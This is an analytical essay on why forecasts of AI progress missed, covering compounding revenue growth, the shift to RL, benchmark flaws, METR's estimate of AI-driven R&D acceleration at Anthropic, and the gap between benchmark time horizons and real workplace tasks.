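Some forecasts missed because they treated an average growth rate as constant. One example concerns revenue rather than capability. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. In an earlier article, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd wrote that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

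The combined revenue of a large, slow-growing company and a small, fast-growing one grows faster each year, even if neither company's growth rate changes. Suppose one has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and the other has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A forecast that extended the first year's growth rate would be too low every year after that. The best AI score can accelerate in a similar way, because it follows the leading company until a faster-improving one catches up, and then rises at the faster company's rate.

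Other forecasts missed because companies changed how they trained models. The seven-month doubling trend in time horizons covered 2019 to early 2025, and for most of that period companies improved their models mainly through pretraining. RL then made models much better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. FrontierMath, Cybench and time horizons all depend heavily on such skills, so this change tended to make forecasts based on the earlier period too low for all three.

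A forecaster may also predict a score correctly and still be wrong about what the model can do, because the test itself can be flawed. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment in which maintainers of open-source projects reviewed fixes that had passed SWE-Bench's automatic tests and would have rejected roughly half. If that proportion held for Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%, maintainers would accept its fixes for about 40% of the problems. Errors in a test can also limit the scores that models can reach. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a forecast of 97% would have been wrong however good the models became.

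### The speed-ups of 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI dates the speed-up that came with reasoning models to April 2024 and estimates it at 90% on the ECI. It found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

A straight-line forecast soon becomes badly wrong after a break in trend as large as the one in the ECI. Suppose the index had been rising by 8 points a year and then sped up by 90%. After two years, the old line would be 14 points too low. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, the forecast time horizon would be too short by a factor of about seven.

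Epoch AI later found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. This would fit the poor results METR found on tasks that need judgement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found a second break. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025. Progress since then had been 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

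The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw results for three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded these models, was 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. An outside forecaster may therefore learn of a break in the trend many months after it happens.

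He also records a poor forecast by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's range is 1.3 to 3.

METR's explanation competes with nostalgebraist's, which is that Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025 because the company adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with the leaders. METR acknowledges that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

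According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR argues that more training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, METR says, but none of them explains why it has lasted. This is a good argument against a single discovery as the explanation but a weaker one against RL, because a company can take a year or more to expand RL from a small part of training to a large one, and moving compute from pretraining to RL need not make total training compute grow any faster.

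The two explanations can also both be partly true. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. RL could account for that 20% increase, or for more if METR's 80% figure is too high.

Outsiders can't easily check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores accelerated is therefore better supported than its explanation of why they did.

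Future scores should help decide between the two explanations. Suppose the old rate was 15 index points a year and the present one is 28.5. If Anthropic was catching up by adopting RL, its progress should eventually fall back towards 15. If AI's help is the main cause, progress should continue at 28.5 or get faster. After a year the two predictions would differ by at least 13.5 points, much more than the error range of a recent model's score.

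### Benchmark trends and work inside the companies

Naam argued in November 2026 that all these trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, models completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is already adjusted upward because researchers sometimes give models ambiguous or impossible tasks. Time horizons calculated from index scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long.

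METR's description of its measure explains part of this. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and its human completion times come from people with no knowledge of the project. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a factor of 10 in the gap at OpenAI, a factor of 3.3 remains, which is less than two doublings. METR has also written that it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

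If the gap between benchmarks and real tasks stayed at a constant factor, progress on real tasks would follow the benchmark trend with a delay. Even a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends implied. If that continues, the benchmark trend will overstate the speed of progress as well as its level.

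The company data may also understate progress because employees choose what to give a model, and they are likely to hand over vaguer and more difficult work as models improve. The success rate on "one-hour tasks" could then stay flat even though newer models would do far better on last year's one-hour tasks. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. A company could measure the effect by saving a sample of real requests and giving them to each new model.

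Naam has shown that, for now, nobody should use a benchmark horizon to estimate how long a task AI can complete at work. But his evidence that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks covers only a few months at one company. The accuracy of *AI 2027* depends heavily on the measure. Its horizons were more than 100 times too long by Naam's comparison, but Mowshowitz calculates that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than *AI 2027* forecast.

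### What an aggregate trend can forecast

Aggregate trends have forecast best over a year or less, while companies kept using the same general methods and the tests still contained tasks that models failed. Averaging helps because a model that does unexpectedly badly on one benchmark may do unexpectedly well on another. The trends did worst when a new method arrived, and earlier scores didn't indicate when that would happen. A forecaster can allow for this by widening the range on the side of faster progress and by checking every few months whether recent results all fall on one side of the trend line.

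Averaging makes a trend reliable but removes information about particular abilities. Epoch publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index score into an expected result, so a forecast of the index gives a rough forecast for every existing test, but not for abilities that no test covers.

Even on existing tests, a model's average score may not show which tasks it will complete. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who had predicted its horizon perfectly would have known that it would complete about half of these tasks, but would not have known which ones.
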